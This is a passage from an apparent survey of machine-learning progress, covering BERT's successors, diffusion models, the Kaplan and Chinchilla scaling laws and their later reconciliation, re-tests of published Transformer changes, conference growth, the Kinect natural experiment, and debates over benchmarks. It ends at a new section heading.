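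Several groups produced variants of BERT within a year. RoBERTa, from Facebook in July 2019, kept the design almost unchanged but trained it for longer on ten times as much text. It scored 88.5 on GLUE, level with XLNet, a more elaborate design published a month earlier. Researchers might otherwise have credited XLNet's new training method with gains that longer training on more text could also produce. ALBERT saved memory by reusing one set of weights in every layer, and DistilBERT was 40% smaller than BERT and slightly less accurate.

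Google published BERT's weights as well as its code. Pretraining the large version had taken four days on 64 of Google's own AI chips, or about 6,100 chip-hours, whereas fine-tuning it took a few hours on one GPU. Researchers studying a language task could start from the published weights and use roughly a thousandth of the compute per trial. In November 2018, the company Hugging Face released a version for PyTorch, the software most academics used, and later expanded it into a library in which users could swap one pretrained model for another by changing a line or two of code. But the weights were of little help to researchers who wanted to change the network's design, because a new design has to be pretrained again.

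### Five years before diffusion models convinced anyone

Diffusion models, which generate images, developed much more slowly. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed them in 2015. Training starts with a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost one to almost zero, until only noise remains. A network learns to remove a small part of this noise. To create a new image, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

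The images that diffusion produced in 2015 were much less convincing than those from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Most researchers in the area worked on adversarial networks instead. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel showed that diffusion could match them. On CIFAR-10 their model achieved a Fréchet inception distance of 3.17, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones. A closely related method by Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had reached 25.3 the year before.

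Data and compute explain little of the delay. CIFAR-10 dated from 2009, and the 2020 network trained on it in under 11 hours on hardware comparable to eight good GPUs. Faster chips surely made it easier to try variants, but researchers in 2015 mainly lacked a simpler training goal and a better network. Ho and colleagues trained their network to predict the noise $\varepsilon$ directly by minimising the squared error, a choice they justified partly with Song and Ermon's theory. They also used a U-Net with added attention layers. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again while keeping the fine detail. The distance measure dates only from 2017, so researchers who thought diffusion images were improving before then had less evidence for it.

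Diffusion models took two more years to come into wide use, and compute mattered more at this stage. The 2020 model ran its network 1,000 times for each image, while an adversarial network needs one pass. Later methods needed far fewer steps. Latent diffusion, from December 2021, also ran the process on a compressed version of the image, with 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432 for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Stable Diffusion, which uses this technique, came out in August 2022. Its weights were public, it ran on a home graphics card, and it spread about as fast as BERT had.

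### Scaling laws as a test of methods

By 2020 a single training run of a leading language model cost millions of dollars, and its developers could usually afford only one. They had to choose the design from much smaller runs. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute $C$. The simplest form is a power law:

$$L = a\,C^{-b} \qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad \log L = \log a - b\log C$$

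On logarithmic axes, this relationship is a straight line. Researchers train models with a method at several small compute budgets, fit a line to the results and extend it to the budget of the large run. Comparing the lines for two methods shows which should perform better at full size.

Two methods compared at a single small size can rank differently at larger sizes. If method A has error $1.00 \times C^{-0.05}$ and method B has error $1.05 \times C^{-0.06}$, A is better at $C = 1$, but B is better once $C$ exceeds about 132.

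| Compute $C$ | Error of A | Error of B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 5.0% worse |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.915 | 2.6% worse |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.3% worse |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 2.0% better |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.458 | 8.5% better |

The lines cross where $C^{0.01} = 1.05$, at $C = 1.05^{100}$, or about 130. A researcher who tests only at $C = 1$ would reject B, although it is the better method at larger scale. A would need six million units of compute to match B at one million. B is a scale-dependent method, meaning that its advantage over the baseline changes with compute. A later section discusses how much of the field's progress came from such methods.

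Two small runs of each method, at $C = 1$ and $C = 10$, would reveal that B is catching up. They would not say reliably when it overtakes. If B's error at $C = 10$ comes out half a per cent too low, the predicted crossing moves to about 55, and if it comes out half a per cent too high, to about 510. Errors of that size are normal. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that retraining a model from a different random start changes its loss by roughly 0.02, which is more than half a per cent of any loss below 4. (Loss here is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.)

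A test can also be too small if its passages are too short. In the same experiments, LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones, so a comparison on short passages would have missed most of the Transformer's advantage.

### The rule of 2020 and its correction

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted power laws to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell as $C^{-0.05}$, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. They also worked out how to divide a budget between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

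$$C \approx 6ND$$

for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. They found that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of data only as $C^{0.27}$. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

Later models followed this advice and sometimes went beyond it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was more than 100 times as large as the biggest model used to fit the scaling laws.

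| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

The last row comes from the correction, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each to find the size with the lowest loss. They concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, each about 3.2-fold for ten times the compute. They predicted that a model a quarter of the size of Gopher, which their own company DeepMind had built, would do better on the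 same compute budget if trained on about four times as much text.

Gopher's compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine used to fit the prediction, so "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested the extrapolation by training the predicted model, Chinchilla. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the much larger Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. It also needed much less compute to run.

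Their fitted formula for the loss helps to explain why:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The second is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. With the unrounded values, the second and third terms are 0.05 and 0.22 for Gopher, a total of 0.27, and 0.09 and 0.14 for Chinchilla, a total of 0.23. Gopher's developers had used most of their compute to reduce the model-size term, which was the smaller of the two.

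*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new rule reached the same loss with 1.75 times less compute for models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and four times less for models the size of Google's PaLM. The 2020 rule was only partly responsible for the wasted compute. It recommended some growth in data, but many developers kept to GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

### Why the small experiments misled

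Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. The 2020 experiments lowered it on the same long schedule for every model, so it was still high partway through a run. Measurements taken at that point made short training look worse than it was.

This explanation was plausible, and it stood for two years before anyone tested it properly. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the earlier experiments and then corrected one feature at a time, in over 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent $a$ in the relation $N \propto C^a$ on one of their two datasets. Equal growth of size and data corresponds to 0.50. (The 2020 figure was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text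 processed per step, brought it down to 0.73.)

| Set-up | Exponent $a$ |
|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and one other setting for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

The schedule turned out to matter little. The larger errors all affected small models most. Leaving out the last layer understated compute by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was more than some of the small models should have trained on in total. They appeared to need a lot of data only because they had to finish the warm-up first. Errors concentrated at one end of a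 line change its slope, which leads to a large mistake when the line is extended a hundredfold.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It started from the 2022 formula, left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, used only model sizes from the 2020 study, and got an exponent close to 0.73.

Porian and colleagues recovered the corrected rule using models with at most 901 million parameters, fewer than the largest model of 2020 had. Their result is evidence against the common view that the 2020 rule proves small experiments can't be trusted. With better settings, OpenAI's researchers might have found the corrected rule on the hardware they had, although Porian's team had the advantage of knowing what answer to look for.

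Later work has confirmed the rule of 2022 and revised some of its details. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refits the loss formula to data from the original study and gets clearly different values, with a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. The new values imply $a = 0.51$, which is closer to the results of the other two analyses than the original formula's 0.46. With these values, Chinchilla still has the lower predicted loss. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the published parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they used.

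The analysis with fixed budgets also has a flaw, because it fits a parabola to a curve that is only approximately parabolic. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this biases the result even on perfect artificial data. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on published data for Meta's Llama 3, they estimate the waste at about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million), or 6.5% of the compute. This error is small compared with the fourfold error of 2020.

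Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model may train a smaller one on far more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Small runs can also help researchers choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the range of the initial weights. These settings strongly affect results, but researchers can't try dozens of them on a model that takes months to train. In an ordinary network, the best learning rate changes with width, the number of units per layer, so the best value for a small model may not be the best for a wider one.

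A simplified calculation shows why. Adam, the usual procedure for adjusting weights, moves each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. A unit with $n$ inputs adds up $n$ such changes, which tend to push in the same direction, so its output shifts by roughly $\eta n$ if the inputs are about 1 in size. With $\eta = 0.001$, the shift is about 0.26 for 256 inputs but about 8 for 8,192 inputs, which is enough to ruin training. Dividing $\eta$ by 32, the ratio of the widths, brings the shift back to about 0.26.

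Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, turned this reasoning into a method called μTransfer in 2021. It prescribes how the initial weights and learning rates of each type of layer should change with width, so that the best settings stay about the same. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than OpenAI's published model of that size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the full training run. The method does not cover settings that prevent memorisation, such as dropout, whose best values also depend on the amount of data.

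Porian and colleagues took a more empirical approach, searching for the best batch size and learning rate on models with 5 to 108 million parameters. They fitted power laws to the results and applied them to models with up to 901 million parameters. This tuning removed the last part of the discrepancy in the table above. Without it, each small model would have run with settings suited to a larger one, and differences in performance would have reflected the settings as well as model size.

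### Re-testing published improvements

By 2021 researchers had published dozens of changes to the Transformer, usually with experiments in which the change helped, yet the most widely used models had adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 in one codebase at Google. They trained each variant on the same text with the same settings and, with a few exceptions, kept either the parameter count or the number of operations close to that of a 223-million-parameter baseline. Then they fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE and two other tasks, and separately trained it to translate. Some of the results:

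| Variant | Parameters (millions) | Training steps per second | Final loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.66 |
| SwiGLU activation | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.00 |
| RMS normalisation | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.45 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.77 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.38 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 3.09 | 1.863 | 73.67 |
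| One set of weights for all layers | 65 | 3.91 | 2.164 | 64.50 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.13 |

Most changes to the Transformer brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mainly small adjustments, such as a new activation function, changes that added parameters or slowed the network down, or changes originally developed in the same codebase used for the tests. The Switch Transformer, for example, was developed in that codebase and has five times as many parameters as the baseline, though it uses only some of them for each token.

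Mistakes in rebuilding the methods could produce the same pattern. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. Each change might also need its own settings. To test this, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. Only two improved on its first result, and the better one lowered its loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. One case can't settle the question for 40 methods, but they also argue, reasonably, that a change that works only after careful tuning is of limited use to other people. Unequal tuning also complicates recent comparisons of optimisers, which a later section covers.

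The SuperGLUE scores may be unreliable. A variant that used a different activation function, GeLU, finished pretraining with the same loss as the baseline, 1.838, but scored 75.79 on SuperGLUE, four points higher. Either GeLU helps fine-tuning in a way that the loss doesn't show, or the baseline's fine-tuning run was unlucky. The study repeated only the early part of pretraining with different random starts, so we can't tell from its results which explanation is right. If the baseline was unlucky, even fewer of the changes helped than the scores suggest.

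Two of the successful changes, SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, later became standard in Llama and other open models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer changes (20 by their count, which includes the baseline) against a baseline with both, at 1.2 billion parameters. On their main measure, average accuracy on 12 tasks, six changes seemed to help, six seemed to do harm, and seven made no clear difference. But with 19 tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 62% if no change has any effect. After a correction for this, two improvements and five harmful changes remained.

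One of the two improvements, HybridNorm, then broke down at three billion parameters in all three attempts. Seven other changes that had beaten the baseline at the smaller size beat it again at the larger one, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, though their ranking changed. All seven comparisons rely on a single baseline run, but that run would have to have scored unusually low to explain the gains, since repeated runs at the smaller size typically differed by only 0.2 points. A test at 1.2 billion parameters can therefore show fairly well whether a change helps, but it is a poor guide to which change helps most.

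Zhao and colleagues also found that methods with similar losses can differ widely in accuracy, which is a problem for ranking methods by loss, as most scaling laws do. Switching to sigmoid attention raised the final loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but lowered accuracy on the 12 tasks by 16 points. A scaling law fitted to its loss could have predicted a large model's loss quite well and still led researchers to choose a method that was much worse at the tasks.

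Some of the rejected changes may, like method B, need a larger model. AttnRes, which lets each layer draw selectively on all earlier ones, may be one of them, since its inventors reported gains in a much larger model of a different type. In this test it scored 6.1 points below the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and 6.7 below at three billion, so the gap was not closing. Checking whether it closes at larger sizes would take a far larger run, and each three-billion-parameter run already occupied two machines for about three days.

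## What the growing number of researchers added, 2010–2026

NeurIPS, the conference where neural network papers had fared badly in 2000, received about 1,200 submissions in 2010 and 21,575 in 2025, an 18-fold rise, or a doubling every 3.6 years. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports the 2025 figure and 5,290 accepted papers. The first meeting, in 1987, had 90 papers, according to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*.

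The two other leading machine learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, also grew. ICML received about 12,100 submissions in 2025. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that LeCun, Bengio and others founded ICLR in 2013 as a venue for deep learning. ICLR received about 11,600 submissions for its 2025 meeting and about 19,500 for 2026. NeurIPS has split its December 2026 meeting among Sydney, Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026).

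Submissions probably grew faster than the number of researchers. The leading conferences reject about three quarters of submissions, and many rejected papers are submitted to the next conference and counted again. Stanford University's AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, a 2.4-fold rise, while submissions to NeurIPS rose almost ninefold. Some of the increase at the leading conferences must come from authors who would once have published elsewhere, or who now write more papers each.

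### How extra people speed up refinement

In the first section's formula, adding researchers to a single group helps only until the group runs out of compute. A whole field is less constrained, because new groups usually bring some compute of their own. They can then help refine a method faster by searching in parallel, checking each other's results and bringing in ideas from elsewhere.

Suppose that one change in 35 improves a method, as in Karpathy's experiment with an AI agent, and that each group tests one change a month. A single group waits 35 months on average for an improvement. With ten groups testing different changes, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is

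$$1 - \left(\tfrac{34}{35}\right)^{10} \approx 25\%$$

so the average wait falls to four months. With 100 groups the chance is 94% and the wait is just over one month. The first tenfold increase in groups shortens the wait almost ninefold, the second less than fourfold, and no further increase can bring it below the month that a trial takes.

This limit matters most when each refinement builds on the one before, as ResNet built on VGG's small detectors. If improvements can be found separately and combined later, 100 groups find nearly three improvements a month and 1,000 groups find nearly thirty. The same reasoning applies to adding AI agents as researchers, which a later section covers.

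More groups also produce more false discoveries. Suppose researchers test 1,000 changes, of which 100 work. Their experiments detect 80% of the changes that work, but also pass 5% of the 900 that don't. The researchers will then announce 80 real improvements and 45 false ones, so 36% of the announcements are wrong. If other groups repeat those 125 experiments with equally good tests, 64 real improvements and about two false ones will pass again. Repeating them adds an eighth to the number of experiments and cuts the share of false claims from 36% to about 3%, but only if other groups are willing to do the work.

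Newcomers bring ideas from other fields too. Diffusion models began with an idea from thermodynamics, and the U-Net that later made them work came from a group analysing microscope images. AI methods also spread to other fields. *From inference to prediction* (2026) found that work using deep learning and AI has grown faster than total scientific output in all four broad domains of science since 2015. Most of the scientists doing this work are probably applying the methods, but they also test them on problems that AI researchers would not have chosen.

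### The Kinect as a natural experiment

AI papers, researchers, compute and results all grew together after 2012, so these trends alone can't show what caused what. The best causal evidence comes from the Kinect, a video game accessory.

On 4 November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, an add-on for its Xbox console that followed players' movements in three dimensions. Adafruit, a company that makes electronics kits, offered $1,000 to the first person to publish software that connected the device to an ordinary computer. Microsoft threatened to involve the police, and Adafruit doubled the prize. Héctor Martín, a Spanish student who did not own an Xbox, won the prize a week after the launch. Until then, researchers in motion sensing had used depth cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000 and had written much of their own code to clean up the images. The Kinect cost $150 and did most of the cleanup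 itself.

*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) used this accident to measure how a cheaper research tool affects researchers' output. Nobody in the field had expected it, so its timing should be unrelated to what they were already planning. The study used a database of engineering and computer science papers to identify 12,549 insiders, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and 9,590 newcomers, who took up the subject only afterwards. Another 160,845 researchers were available for comparison.

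Furman and Teodoridis matched each group with researchers who had similar records in 2007–2010, including how much they published, how many co-authors they had and how varied their topics were. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same period. The comparison group shows what would have happened without the new tool, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

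| Group | Papers per year, 2007–2010 | Papers per year, 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 1.182 | 1.249 |
| Their comparison group | 1.214 | 1.153 |
| Newcomers | 1.068 | 1.676 |
| Their comparison group | 1.086 | 1.022 |

Insiders' output rose by 5.7% while that of their comparison group fell by 5.0%, an effect of about 11% (1.057 / 0.950 ≈ 1.11). The same calculation gives 67% for newcomers. In the full model, which also controls for career age and for fixed differences between people and between years, the effects are 9% for insiders and 65% for newcomers. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 5–12% and 59–70%.

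Insiders also covered 8% more topics a year than the comparison group, and newcomers covered 65% more. The tool also attracted people at the start of their careers. Of the authors who first appeared in the database in 2010, 1.0% had a paper on motion sensing that year. By 2014 the share was 2.5%, or 2,985 people.

The estimate for newcomers is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Furman and Teodoridis classed people as newcomers if they published on motion sensing after the launch, so every newcomer had at least one paper in the later period, while people in the comparison group could have had none. Excluding the motion-sensing papers reduces the effect from 65% to 36%. Even that may be too high, because people who successfully enter a new subject are likely to be advancing in their careers anyway, and matching on earlier records can't remove that difference. The 9% estimate for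 insiders is more trustworthy because they were classed by their work before the launch.

Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the work the Kinect saved from the effects of its low price and the publicity around it. They think the saved work mattered more, and point out that rich and poor institutions both gained highly cited papers. Their results resemble those for shared tools in biology. In one study they cite, public collections of research materials raised the number of papers referring to those materials by 50–125%. In another, open access to certain laboratory mice raised the number of papers using them by 22–43%.

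The result applies only partly to AI. The closest parallel is a published model such as BERT, which saved researchers both money and specialised work. Compute is different because it is a running cost, and a group needs more of it each time it trains a larger model. Early graphics cards were cheap but required new programming skills, so they would have helped newcomers less than the Kinect did. A benchmark differs from a depth camera because it makes results comparable. Because the study counts papers, it shows that a better tool can draw people into a subject and make them publish more, but not that the subject then advances faster.

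### Large fields and harder ideas

Chu and Evans (2021) suggest in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that adding researchers may not speed up a field's progress. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a subject produces more papers in a year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already famous. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, its most cited 1% received 8.6% of all citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%. The ranking of the most cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely ever to join it.

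Chu and Evans think that readers and reviewers who face too many papers judge a new idea by how it relates to well-known work rather than on its merits, so unfamiliar ideas get little attention. Their evidence is a correlation between the size of a field and citations, which measure fame better than progress. The Transformer is an obvious counterexample, since it spread quickly when AI was already a very large field. A shared test may explain the difference, because a reader who has no time to study a paper can still see that it beat the record. A shared test doesn't help an idea that has yet to beat the record, as Bourlard complained about speech recognition in 1995.

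In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked at what each researcher contributes. They write the growth rate $g$ of some technology as

$$g = \alpha \times S$$

where $S$ is the number of researchers and $\alpha$ their average productivity. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so $\alpha$ has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its old value. This bears directly on AI, because those chips supply its compute.

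Submissions to NeurIPS grew by about the same factor in only 15 years. If AI methods had improved at a constant rate, progress per paper would have fallen by that factor too. Productivity can fall even if the extra researchers are useful and don't get in each other's way. The easy ideas may have been found first, in which case the field needs more people just to keep its pace. A later section covers Douglas and Verstyuk's attempt to directly estimate the contribution of researchers in AI.

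### Claimed gains that vanished in re-tests

As the number of AI papers grew, some reported progress that had not happened. In three areas, researchers later compared published methods on equal terms.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using scores for its actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested several leading algorithms on simulated robots. They ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random numbers at the start, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average scores differed so much that a researcher using a standard statistical test would have concluded that one group used a better method. Different programmers' versions of the same algorithm also gave very different scores. Many papers at the time reported five runs or fewer, so some of their claimed improvements could have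 come from luck or differences in code.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) tested generative adversarial networks, the image generators that most researchers then preferred to diffusion models. It compared the original 2014 design with six variants, mostly newer, using the same network and tuning budget for each. With enough tuning and restarts, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the better of the two versions proposed in 2014. Repeating the experiments would take almost seven years on a single GPU, which helps to explain why the inventors of individual variants had not made such a comparison.

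Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a program can search for images like a given one. By 2020, papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods over ten years old. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested old and new methods on photographs of birds, cars and products, using the same network and equally careful tuning, and found that the improvements were marginal at best. Earlier papers had often used a better network for the new method than for the old one, and some had tuned their methods on the test images.

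Uneven tuning can produce such gains without dishonesty. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An author runs the baseline once and tries 20 settings of her own method, none of which makes a real difference. The best of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so her method will appear to win by about 0.9 points. If the next author treats that score as the record to beat, the apparent gain grows further.

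Researchers in a small field could make the same mistakes. Growth probably makes them more common, because more authors compete for places at the same conferences and reviewers have less time to check a baseline. But a large field also has more people willing to run a re-test. *Position* (2026) cites related findings, including one that a method's rank often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method. It argues that researchers should value ideas and purpose-built experiments above small gains on a leaderboard.

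The harm from illusory progress is hard to measure, but generative adversarial networks give some idea of it. Researchers published variants that were hardly better than the 2014 original, while diffusion models, which later outperformed them all, received little attention.

### The load on peer review

Each paper at a large AI conference receives about four reviews, so NeurIPS needed roughly 86,000 reviews in 2025. The reviewers are volunteers, often with submissions of their own, and they work to a fixed timetable. Some authors complained that year that they could not answer objections senior reviewers had raised late. NeurIPS replied that giving them a fair chance to respond would have added weeks to the process and disrupted conference planning.

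NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its decisions are by sending a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 26% of the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. Decisions were already fairly random in 2014, and they did not become noticeably more so as submissions rose fivefold, from 1,678 to 9,122. In 2021, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

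Submissions have more than doubled since then, and reviewers can now use language models. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, screened 75,800 reviews for ICLR's 2026 meeting and classified 21% as entirely written by AI. That figure depends on how accurate the software is, and some reviewers may have used a model only to phrase their own opinions.

Peer review affects the pace of research less in AI than in most sciences, because authors usually put their papers online before review. An unlucky rejection therefore delays the author's career more than the spread of the idea. Reviewers could still catch weak baselines, but they lack the time. NeurIPS now also includes papers from journals, whose reviewers don't have to meet the conference's deadlines, but it selected only 88 for 2026.

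### Fast agreement and a single approach

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks let many researchers work together quickly, but that this had drawbacks. In most sciences, they write, a field may take years to adopt or forget a claim, because researchers weigh its accuracy, simplicity, cost and power to explain. A benchmark replaces these judgements with one number that anybody can check.

Their clearest example of fast agreement is DARPA's first speech contest in 1987, which set a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a hidden Markov model from BBN. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled the dispute. It was settled after the statistical system won narrowly in 1987 and clearly the following year, against a larger field.

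Koch and Peterson argue that this reliance on benchmarks led to a "monoculture" of ever larger neural networks. When publication depends on the best score, the safest plan is to slightly change the current best method. Neural networks gained more than other methods from graphics cards and large datasets, so after 2012 the best method was nearly always a neural network. The companies with the most data and compute then had a strong incentive to keep building larger ones. Qualities that the benchmark did not measure lost their influence. For example, machine learning papers once plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed which methods learned well from little data, but a table of final accuracies leaves this out.

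Koch and Peterson estimated how often AI papers used each family of methods from 1993 to 2018. The rate for neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while the rates for the others stayed flat. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, lists boosting, Bayesian networks and support vector machines among the methods that faded in this way.

Because the field grew rapidly, the flat line means that the older methods' share shrank. But about as many people as before kept working on them, and the newcomers chose neural networks. This is weaker evidence of harm than a fall in absolute numbers would be. Koch and Peterson also write that the design of neural networks saw essentially no major innovation between 2017 and 2021, although diffusion models became competitive in 2020. Nobody knows what the neglected methods would have achieved with as much effort as neural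 networks received. They may have lost because benchmarks were too narrow, or because they were worse.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the argument, describes a cycle. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large neural networks excel at it. Because these networks are so hard to interpret, reviewers can't easily judge them in other ways, so the field relies on benchmarks even more. On this account, a shared test doesn't lead to a single approach by itself. Speech researchers in the 1990s and machine learning researchers in the 2000s also had benchmarks, and in machine learning several families of methods coexisted because none could greatly outperform the others with the data and computers of the time.

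### Many researchers on few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured whether work had also concentrated on fewer datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to the data they used, and studied 133 tasks such as face recognition. For each task, they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. If papers use $n$ datasets $x_1, \dots, x_n$ times, with a mean of $\bar{x}$, the version for small samples is

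$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \times \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient of dataset use is 0 when researchers use all the datasets for a task equally often and 1 when they use only one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60, the value for five datasets used 60, 18, 10, 6 and 6 times. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015. The rise was smaller in language research, where groups more often built datasets for their own task.

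In half of the tasks, at least 58% of the papers that used a dataset had borrowed it from another task. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their methods on data collected for image generation. The diffusion result of 2020, for instance, relied on CIFAR-10, a recognition dataset. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all recorded uses, which gives them considerable influence over what the field tries to solve. The catalogue was partly crowdsourced and covers recent papers best, but the trend persisted in several checks.

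The main reply is that results are comparable only because researchers concentrate on a few tests. If 100 papers each use one of five datasets and are spread evenly among them, two papers picked at random share a dataset 19% of the time. With the 60–18–10–6–6 split, they share one 40% of the time, so about twice as many pairs of methods can be compared directly. Koch and colleagues partly agree, calling some concentration "necessary and healthy" because a community has to work with a benchmark for a while before it can trust the results. They add that ready-made datasets let groups take part that could never afford to build their own.

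In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to overcome the stigma attached to deep learning. Kyunghyun Cho doesn't consider academic benchmarks special, and thinks researchers could evaluate methods much better if they weren't trying to publish as many papers as possible.

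The new test sets that Recht and colleagues built support the reply on one point, because they ranked methods in almost the same order as the original ImageNet test did, even after ten years of concentrated work on ImageNet. They can't resolve the complaint about neglected approaches, because a method that nobody developed can't be ranked. Comparing methods requires many groups to use the same test at the same time, but they don't have to keep it for a decade. DARPA's managers regularly replaced their speech tasks, and Wilson wants academic benchmarking to continue with new benchmarks. Scores on a new test can't be compared directly with past scores, so groups have to rerun their baselines after each replacement, which takes more computing power as models grow.

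## Estimating what compute, data, methods and researchers contributed, 2013–2026

In most of the cases so far, compute, data, tests and people improved together, so it was hard to tell which produced a given advance. Since 2013, researchers have tried to estimate each one's contribution statistically by comparing the results of many systems. Their estimates of how fast AI methods improve range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measure different things.

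### Measuring what compute does not explain

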